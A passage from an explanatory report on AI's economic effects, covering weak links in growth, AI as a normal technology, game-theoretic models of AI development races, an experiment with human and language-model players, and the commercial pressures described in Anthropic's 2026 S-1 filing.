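| 10 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 2 |

Unlimited productivity in half of the economy only doubles total output. The example assumes that nobody changes jobs. If the first set had employed half of the workers and they could all move to the second without becoming less productive, B would double and total output would reach 4, still far short of explosive growth.

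More generally, if AI gives unlimited productivity to tasks that make up a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which is about 2% of US GDP, and to all the cognitive work that a person could do remotely with a computer, which they put at a third of GDP for the purpose of the example. The last row of the table below applies the same formula to 95% of the economy.

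| Tasks with unlimited productivity | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2%) | 1.007 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (33%) | 1.14 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Almost everything (95%) | 2.7 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

At an elasticity of 1 or more, unlimited productivity in any of these would make total output unlimited. The size of the change therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists can measure only in an economy like the present one. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and cite a study that found 0.4 to 0.5 for a related elasticity, between capital and labour, but neither figure comes from an economy in which machines do nearly everything.

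Research also has weak links. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices (a standard mathematical operation) very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. An AI system that speeds up every calculation in a laboratory may therefore speed up discovery much less.

### How slow is slow?

Jones and Tonetti combined the feedback loop and the weak links in one model to project growth. If machines improve at the historical pace of private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth reaches about 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This faster scenario starts from growth of 4.2%, about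 twice the current US rate, so it describes an acceleration that hasn't yet shown up in the economy as a whole.

In the slower version, growth looks almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3% of tasks for ever, so we can't tell from today's growth figures which will happen. Growth eventually explodes if machines do everything, but if people keep some tasks, it falls back to the rate at which they get better at that work.

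The case for slower change is mostly historical. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts Jones's observation that the past 150 years brought electrification, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, and that many of these also automated part of the work of research. Yet American growth stayed close to 2% a year. On this view, steady growth depended on a stream of such inventions, and AI may be the next one.

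Jones and Tonetti support this with an estimate that 87% of the growth in American business productivity since 1950 would not have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after that year. The estimate is shaky because they relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated each year, which they admit is a "heroic measurement". They also set the rate at which people improve at their tasks, 0.5% a year, partly by introspection, and they call all their numbers preliminary.

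### What would remove the bottleneck?

Machines would remove this bottleneck most completely by doing every essential task more cheaply than people do. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include calming a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Most of these jobs involve physical work, so capable robots would matter more than another improvement in software.

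Firms could also learn to do without the human step by redesigning the product or the process. The elasticity in the formula would then be higher over long periods than it appears in data from a few decades. Or AI could make people much better at the tasks they keep. If an AI assistant made electricians more productive, for example, their work would be less of a weak link and would limit output less.

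Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint on growth. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, three times the rate in Jones and Tonetti's faster version, because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. The two disagree about AI and robots as much as about economics.

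Weak links may keep AI's economic effects small over the next decade, but that would not show that the systems are safe. Jones notes that damaging one link of a chain can do great harm, so AI that is superhuman only at software could help a criminal break into the financial system or a virology laboratory long before it raises GDP much.

### AI as a normal technology

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches to a machine as soon as it's cheaper than a worker, but real firms take longer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that this delay will set the pace of AI's effects, which they expect to unfold over decades.

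Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on their 2025 essay of that name, divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. People learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. Better models directly speed up only the first stage. The last stage can be slow. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

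Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They compare AI to electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean minor, and they think their expectations for its effects on work are at the more aggressive end of the range among economists. They expect these effects to be gradual even if capabilities advance quickly, and they don't predict that AI will stop improving. They therefore think a new model shouldn't change anyone's mind about their thesis, whether it is disappointing or spectacular.

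They also doubt that all the productivity gains will be worth having. In a field as competitive as law, better tools for everyone can leave no one better off. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit produce twice as many documents, the lawyers become more productive without making the outcome any fairer.

Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI develops into superintelligence within a few years. He thinks the central issue is recursive self-improvement, Good's idea of machines designing better machines. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the technology itself, so a better design can't overcome them. Improving a model doesn't change a hospital's liability rules, for example. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

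### The electric motor

Electricity is the standard historical example of a new technology taking effect slowly. David (1990), an economic historian, found that in 1899, two decades after Edison introduced his light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took roughly another twenty years to reach 50%. David (1989) remarked that people in 1900 might have said they could see dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

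Factory owners had little to gain from electricity at first. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved some fuel but left the shafts, belts and layout unchanged. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory around the flow of work, which often required a new building. Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* reports that David linked the spread of these smaller motors to a rise of five percentage points in annual productivity growth between 1919 and 1929.

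*A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes how steam and information technology also raised productivity only after a slow reorganisation of the economy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2017) argued that the same kind of lag best explained why productivity growth was weak despite impressive advances in AI. Measured productivity may even fall at first, because firms spend heavily on training and reorganisation before that spending produces anything they can sell.

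But the electric motor supports only part of the case for modest effects. Its gains were very large, although they took forty years to arrive.

### Will AI spread faster than electricity did?

AI already avoids one of the delays that slowed electricity. A household in 1900 had to wait for a power line, whereas a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of users in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, but think this has made adoption as a whole only slightly faster. People still have to find out what the model is good for, and their employers still have to change how they work.

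Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies a less obvious assumption behind the slow timeline, that each advance in AI must wait until the previous one is in wide use. Slow adoption will hold back capability too if developers need experience from hospitals and factories to build the next system. But if they can build it in the laboratory, AI could become much more capable while the economy lags far behind, and the systems that firms eventually adopt would be far better than the ones they started evaluating.

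*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. The objection has some force. Electricity's effects were slowed by the need to reorganise factories, and an AI system that could do the work of engineers and managers might help with that kind of reorganisation, which an electric motor couldn't do. The system would still need permission from regulators and the trust of the firm's owners, and it couldn't pour concrete without robots.

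### What the economy shows so far

AI adoption looks much larger when measured by the number of users than by hours of work. Narayanan's slides report that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Acemoglu's formula implies that this use raised productivity by roughly 0.07% to 0.5%, if those hours correspond to the same share of GDP and AI saved 14.4% on them. Between about a tenth and three-quarters of the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years would then already have happened. Either amount would be hard to see in national statistics.

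Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically. Much of the obstacle had been having to pick a model from a menu, and a company can fix that much faster than a hospital can change its procedures. Progress was slower in medicine, where the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis went from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

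Studies of individual firms generally find that AI raises productivity, but Karger and colleagues concluded in a March 2026 review that any effect on the whole economy is still hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations. This is consistent with Acemoglu's forecast, but also with the early years of a much larger change, since electricity's effect on productivity would have been just as hard to find in 1900.

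The evidence on jobs is more disputed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that after generative AI came into wide use, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to it fell by 13% relative to other workers. In an August 2026 update, they estimated the gap at 19%. Wages in the exposed jobs rose, which suggests firms were keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.

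Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers in Denmark. But they could also see which employers had adopted generative AI, and the fall was no larger at those firms. If AI were replacing beginners, its effect should be strongest at the firms that use it. Something else, such as weaker demand in the most exposed industries, may therefore explain at least part of the decline. Employers may also have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do the work soon, and comparing firms by their current use of AI could miss that effect.

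Other studies of the United States find little disruption overall. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable, and Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022 but wages there had not fallen. Beginners could still be seriously affected, because workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations are such a small part of the workforce that even a 19% gap in their employment would barely change the national totals.

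## Why would rivals accept risks that none of them wants?

Rivals can start a race to build AI without agreeing on how large its economic effects will be. They need only think that being first is worth a great deal and that they can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Game theorists have modelled how much danger rivals would accept in this situation, and how the danger changes with the number of competitors, the size of the leader's advantage and what each rival knows about the others. They assume that careless development can end in disaster, so their models aren't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

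### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is equally likely to be any value between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

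A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, so µ measures how much ability matters compared with dropping precautions. If µ is 10, a weak team can rarely catch a strong one by taking more risk, but if µ is 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on how much risk each team takes.

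Suppose two teams compete with e = 1 and µ = 1.5, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If both take every precaution, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 56.4%. If it wins, its project has a 90% chance of succeeding, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.564 = 0.508, slightly more than before. The other team has the same reason to cut its safety, and each cut gives the rival a reason to make another.

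They stop at a safety level of 0.75, where each expects 0.375. A team that returned to full safety on its own would expect only 0.347, and one that cut further to 0.5 would expect 0.326. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. The two hardware shops that both opened on Sundays were in one too. The teams now face a 25% risk of disaster, although neither likes risk or misjudges it, and each would have been better off if both had stayed at full safety.

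The general formula comes from weighing a small cut in safety, ε. If every team has the same safety level s, a team that cuts by ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the gain from winning is the difference, se. Against this, the team wins 1/n of the time anyway, and its project is then ε more likely to end in disaster. At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

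se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if µ is at least en. The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. A team gains as much as before by cutting corners on safety, but it suffers from its own recklessness only when it wins, which now happens one time in five instead of one in two.

### When teams know their own strength

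Next, Armstrong and colleagues let each team learn its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A stronger team can afford more precautions and still win, so safety rises with capability. Weighing a small cut as before gives

s(x) · e(n − 1) = x · (1 − s′(x)),

where s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The strongest of n teams has an average capability of nµ/(n + 1), so the risk of disaster, for µ below en − e + 1, is

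1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

In the two-team example, when each team knows its own capability, its safety is half that capability. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. That is twice the risk when the teams don't know their own capability.

One reason is that a weak team now knows it is weak. It will probably lose, so it has little to lose by being reckless, which gives it some chance of winning. Strong teams are also under pressure to cut safety, because the scores are closer together. When no team knew its capability, all chose a safety level of 0.75, and their scores were spread over a range of 1.5. Once strong teams spend half their capability on precautions, the scores are spread over only 0.75, so the same cut in safety overtakes twice as many potential rivals. Even the strongest possible team now chooses a safety level of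 just 0.75, the same as before.

### When everyone knows who is ahead

If all capabilities are public, safety depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then also roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It therefore leaves the leader alone as long as

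s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without prompting the second team to challenge it, so its safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or 1 if the lead is larger than e. When e = 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.5, but one that is 0.1 ahead can maintain only 0.1. A larger lead lowers the risk because the second team can no longer win by being reckless.

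In the two-team example, the lead averages 0.5 and the risk of disaster is about 52%. The risk is slightly above 50% because a team can't be more than completely safe, so any lead beyond 1 adds no safety. The table gives the risk for µ = 1.5 at two levels of enmity, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
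|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but public information is safer than private information when enmity is lower. Halving the enmity doubles the safety that a given lead allows under public information, whereas with private information and two teams, it raises a team's safety by only a third, from x/2 to x/1.5.

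More competitors can sometimes lower the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, a weak team that takes risks wins only if all its rivals are weak too. This becomes less likely as teams join. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to the safe case in which nobody knows their own capability, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. This is less true now that developers test one another's released models within days, though they can still hide unreleased ones. The model therefore doesn't lead to a simple recommendation on secrecy. If developers hid their progress, they might race less closely, but they would also find it harder to build the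 trust that lowers enmity.

The danger in all these cases comes mainly from the assumptions that precautions always slow a team down and that only the first team gets the prize. A developer would have less reason to cut safety work if that work also made its product more reliable, and so easier to sell, or if the developer expected to earn nearly as much by finishing second. In the model, every team can also choose complete safety, so a team without rivals would cause no disasters. But if nobody knows how to make very advanced AI safe, some of the danger would remain after the race ended.

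### Adding luck

In the basic model the highest score always wins, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Research is less predictable than that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part in a race between two states. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the chance that the first state wins is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

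where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718 and m measures how decisive a lead is. Suppose one state's score is 0.1 higher. It wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and neither state has any reason to cut corners.

Risk therefore generally rises as a race becomes more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. By that reasoning, someone who thinks larger versions of today's AI systems will become AGI should expect a more dangerous race than someone who thinks AGI still needs an unknown breakthrough. Nobody has measured m for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that it is difficult to quantify.

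Luck also changes the effect of knowing a rival's strength. In the plotted case (µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9), public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above 6. Under public information, the danger comes from close races, and both sides have much less to gain from cutting corners when luck plays a large part in deciding those races. Under private information, it comes mostly from weak states that don't know how they compare with their rivals, and their behaviour changes more slowly as luck matters more. Even without luck, the basic model's formulas give a risk of about 49.5% in both cases for these values. The case for keeping rivals ignorant of each other's progress is therefore weak here, although a state that doesn't know even its own capability is never more dangerous than one that does.

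In the model so far, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice the losers also build and test dangerous systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the model so that the loser's precautions matter too, and found that both sides then take fewer precautions. In the earlier two-team example with no information, if the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, safety falls from 0.75 to 0.375 and the risk of disaster rises from 25% to 62.5%. Each side now controls only half of the safety it depends on, so it loses less by neglecting its share. This result may be the most relevant to AI, where several companies train and release powerful models at about the same time.

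Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of information with historical cases. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that it was narrowly behind and hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme hidden, so its rivals didn't know they had fallen behind and didn't speed up in response. The cases fit the model, but they also differ in other ways, such as South Africa's neighbours having far less capacity to race than the United States had in 1957.

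The rule that a larger lead makes a race safer also has an exception. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues report its finding that a larger lead lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A government that sees its rival's victory as intolerable may use a dangerous technology because it is far behind. Whether a large American lead over China would make AI safer therefore depends partly on what China's leaders think would happen if they lost.

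### Racing for a prize with negative value

In the basic model, teams would still rather build the AI at the equilibrium level of risk than have nobody build it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that firms may keep racing even when they would prefer that nobody build it.

In one model of the race to AGI, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner, yet the firms still race.

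An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth £100 billion to the firm that builds it, and a catastrophe would cost every firm £150 billion, whoever caused it. With two firms, the chance of catastrophe is 30%, so reaching AGI first is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = £25 billion. With five firms, the chance is 50%, and reaching AGI first is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −£25 billion. Letting a rival win is worth −£75 billion, which is £50 billion worse, because the firm gets no prize and still faces the same risk of catastrophe.

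Dziuda explained the reasoning to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why the heads of some AI companies warn about the technology while spending heavily to build it. It could also explain why a company would ask for regulation, since rules that also bind its rivals would let it take more care without falling behind. But a company that thinks the danger is small and warns about it to gain attention might behave the same way.

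The argument depends on the catastrophe being as bad for bystanders as for the firm that causes it. If the responsible firm could expect ruinous lawsuits while its rivals carried on, staying out of the race would look much better. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds conditions in which firms deploy as quickly as possible even though the expected value is negative, and argues that well-designed liability would deter them. The argument also depends on the catastrophe being likely even if the firm stays out. If one company is so far ahead that nobody else would reach AGI for years, it can remove much of the near-term danger by slowing down.

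Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but that the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that with few firms, more resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can work on safety as well as speed. Limits on computing power may therefore reduce the risk when many firms are racing but increase it when only a few are. In the model, if one firm can convince the others that it will go more slowly and carefully, they slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

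### Would a developer stop if the others did?

The hardware shopkeepers faced a prisoner's dilemma, because each opened on Sundays whatever the other did. In the invented example, each of the five firms wants to race if the other four do. But if the other four stopped, it would rather stop too, because building AGI at that level of risk is worth −£25 billion to it and leaving AGI unbuilt is worth £0. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two equilibria, one in which everyone races and one in which everyone stops, and which one the players reach depends on how much they trust one another. An agreement is much easier to keep in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody who believes the others will keep it wants to cheat.

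Small changes in the payoffs can turn one kind of game into the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either race to superintelligence or accept a moratorium. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing has an 85% chance of being safe. For simplicity, suppose the countries are evenly matched, a disaster is worth 0, and a country that races alone is sure to win. Each country then expects 1 − W/2 if both pause, while a country that breaks the moratorium expects 0.85, so breaking it is the better choice only when W is above 0.3.

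- If W is 0.2, pausing together is worth 0.9, so neither country wants to race alone.
- If W is 0.8, pausing together is worth only 0.6, so each country races whatever the other does.

The ranking of the two outcomes reverses at W = 0.3. Even below that point, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, so a moratorium would still need a way to reassure each side that the other will not race.

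Much of the difference between the models' results comes from what their builders assume about W. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma in which they all cut work on alignment (keeping AI acting as people intend) to the bare minimum. That conclusion follows almost immediately from the paper's assumption that states value being ahead of their rivals more than they value safety. A model can't show whether real governments and companies value a lead that highly, because that depends on what they believe.

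Most of these models also treat the race as a single decision, while real developers can watch each other and respond. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in which two firms keep adjusting their speed. In that model, the firms race endlessly if the risk of disaster is low, but a high risk rules this out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard* also has its own model of racing. One of the three components it calculates is the "hazard externality", the part of the danger that a developer ignores because it falls on others.

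### People playing the race for money

A model can show what calculating players would do, but real people may be more careful or more reckless. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported how 338 people behaved in a simple race, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited the participants online, paired them up and told each to act for a company competing for "technological supremacy".

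In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. When their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. At the end of the race, however, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had chosen it in every round.

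From the rules, we can calculate what two players would earn on average in a race of nine rounds, the expected length, if both always made the same choice. The last column shows how often participants actually chose Unsafe from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Actual Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61.2 points | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27.2 points | 55.8% |
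| 90% | 59 points | 6.8 points | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two players who both choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who both choose Safe, so racing doesn't leave them worse off. At 60%, choosing Unsafe together cuts each player's expected earnings by more than half. But a player who always chose Safe against an Unsafe opponent would lose the race and collect only 5.4 points, so Unsafe can still be the better reply. The 60% group faced the situation closest to the problem in the race models, and its members chose Unsafe more often than not.

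Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han published their main hypotheses, which were that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a person's attitude to risk would affect how safely they played. The data supported neither. Unsafe choices were almost equally common at 60% and 90%, and participants' choices in a separate gambling task didn't predict how they played the race.

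People did choose Unsafe more often at the 10% risk level, but the researchers added that group after seeing the first results. Its makeup was also different, with about 69% of its members South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality and the other recorded characteristics, the difference between the risk levels was no longer statistically significant.

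The better-known findings are more likely to be flukes because they come from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns they had not predicted. The strongest was that players tended to copy their opponents. In the fullest analysis, for a player who had just chosen Safe and whose position in the race was average, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. The regression planned in advance to test risk preferences allowed each pair to have its own general level of recklessness. In that regression, the effect was less than half as large on the scale used in the analysis, and it just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057, where the usual threshold is 0.05).

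The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker still, although the paper takes its title from this idea. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This association is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). In simpler versions of the analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

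The experiment can't show that competition causes recklessness, because every participant had a rival. Testing that would have required a comparison group that played alone with the same rewards for speed. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so participants were gambling with their own winnings, while an AI developer may be gambling with other people's safety. Some people are more careful when strangers could be hurt, and others are less careful when they won't bear the harm themselves, so we can't tell from this experiment whether developers in a real race would take more or less care than the participants did.

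It suggests that people can continue a risky race when the personal cost is high, at least for stakes of a few pounds. If the copying effect holds up in a preregistered test, it would matter more for developers than the overall rate of Unsafe choices, because a company that copies its rivals' shortcuts might also copy their restraint.

### Language models playing the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put AI language models in the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han were among them, so this isn't an independent check of the human results. The seven models behaved very differently from one another. Over the first five rounds, they chose Unsafe at rates that included the following:

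| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices followed a different pattern. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a human player's next choice but a poor predictor of GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe much less often than people did, yet its choices followed the opponent's last move about as closely as people's did.

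A language model can give a sensible-looking answer without understanding the game, so Pham and colleagues tested a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on how the game works. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always looked up the payoff for a single round correctly. But it worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the comparison, so some of the differences between those models may reflect confusion about the game rather than strategy.

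Models also chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often when told that the executive they were playing had a taste for risk than when told the executive was very cautious. Among people, a measured taste for gambling made almost no difference. A model's rate of Unsafe play may therefore depend more on its instructions than on any fixed attitude to danger.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily as players were added, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is a poor test of the claim that more competitors make a race more dangerous.

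These results provide very little evidence about how the people who run AI companies respond to a rival. They would matter more if companies handed decisions about testing and release to AI agents. The safety of those decisions could then depend on which model a company used and the wording of the model's instructions.

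## What does market competition do to AI companies' decisions?

Game theory can identify the conditions in which developers gain by racing, but only companies' accounts and decisions show whether real developers are under that pressure. Much of the financial evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the Claude developer's business and risks to prospective investors. Anthropic earns almost all its revenue from AI, so the commercial pressures are easier to see in its figures than in those of Google or Meta, which also earn money from advertising.

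### The newest model earns the money

Anthropic's sales reached $11.6 billion between April and June 2026, up from $787 million in the same months of 2025, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Part-year figures in such filings are usually unaudited. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old.

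How much revenue Anthropic would lose by releasing nothing for six months depends on what rivals offer in the meantime. The loss wouldn't necessarily be 80%. Customers tend to move to the newest model when it appears, so new models would bring in a high share of revenue even if Anthropic had no rivals.

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 hint at that cost. Revenue grew by 45%, after growing by 145% in the previous quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi attributes much of the slowdown to Anthropic's models having become less useful relative to its rivals', when OpenAI's new model, Astra, was impressive. But thezvi also mentions claims that demand is seasonal, and a company whose revenue grows by 45% in three months is not being driven out of business. The third-quarter revenue figure of $16.8 billion also comes from Bloomberg and does not appear in the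 S-1 filing.

### Bills that fall due anyway

Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion to use chips and servers. Yeni Şafak calculates that this is nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026, though at the third-quarter pace it would be about six years. The largest contracts are with Google, Amazon and SpaceX, and CNA reports that Anthropic must make many of the payments regardless of how much of the capacity it uses. Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also develop rival models.

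Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the SpaceX contract alone at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

Fixed costs make delay expensive. A developer that holds a model back for two months of extra testing still has to pay for the computers it would have used to earn money from that model.

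Anthropic isn't close to running out of money, though. According to thezvi, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. It made its first operating profit, of almost $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. Its reported loss of about $80 billion for the first half of the year came mostly from accounting charges linked to its own rising value. Its future commitments put more pressure on it, because it signed these contracts expecting rapid growth.

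Investors also expect growth. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, as growth slowed and prices fell. Valuations are uncertain before a company lists its shares, and the Wall Street Journal's range of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion for the listing came from unnamed people. Investors will have little power to order Anthropic to speed up, because its founders will keep control. The founders could accept slower growth, but they would still have to pay for the computers.

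### Customers who can leave

Customers can switch between AI models much more easily than a factory could switch from steam to electricity. A programmer often only has to change a few lines of code. Yeni Şafak reports that at Vercel, a platform for software developers, the share of text traffic handled by open-weight models (which anyone with the hardware can download and run) rose from 13% in April 2026 to more than half in August. OpenAI cut prices by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September.

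Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money that Vercel's customers spent. Many customers apparently send routine work to a cheap model but pay much more for a better one when the work is difficult. This rewards a developer for being ahead, but only briefly. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long.

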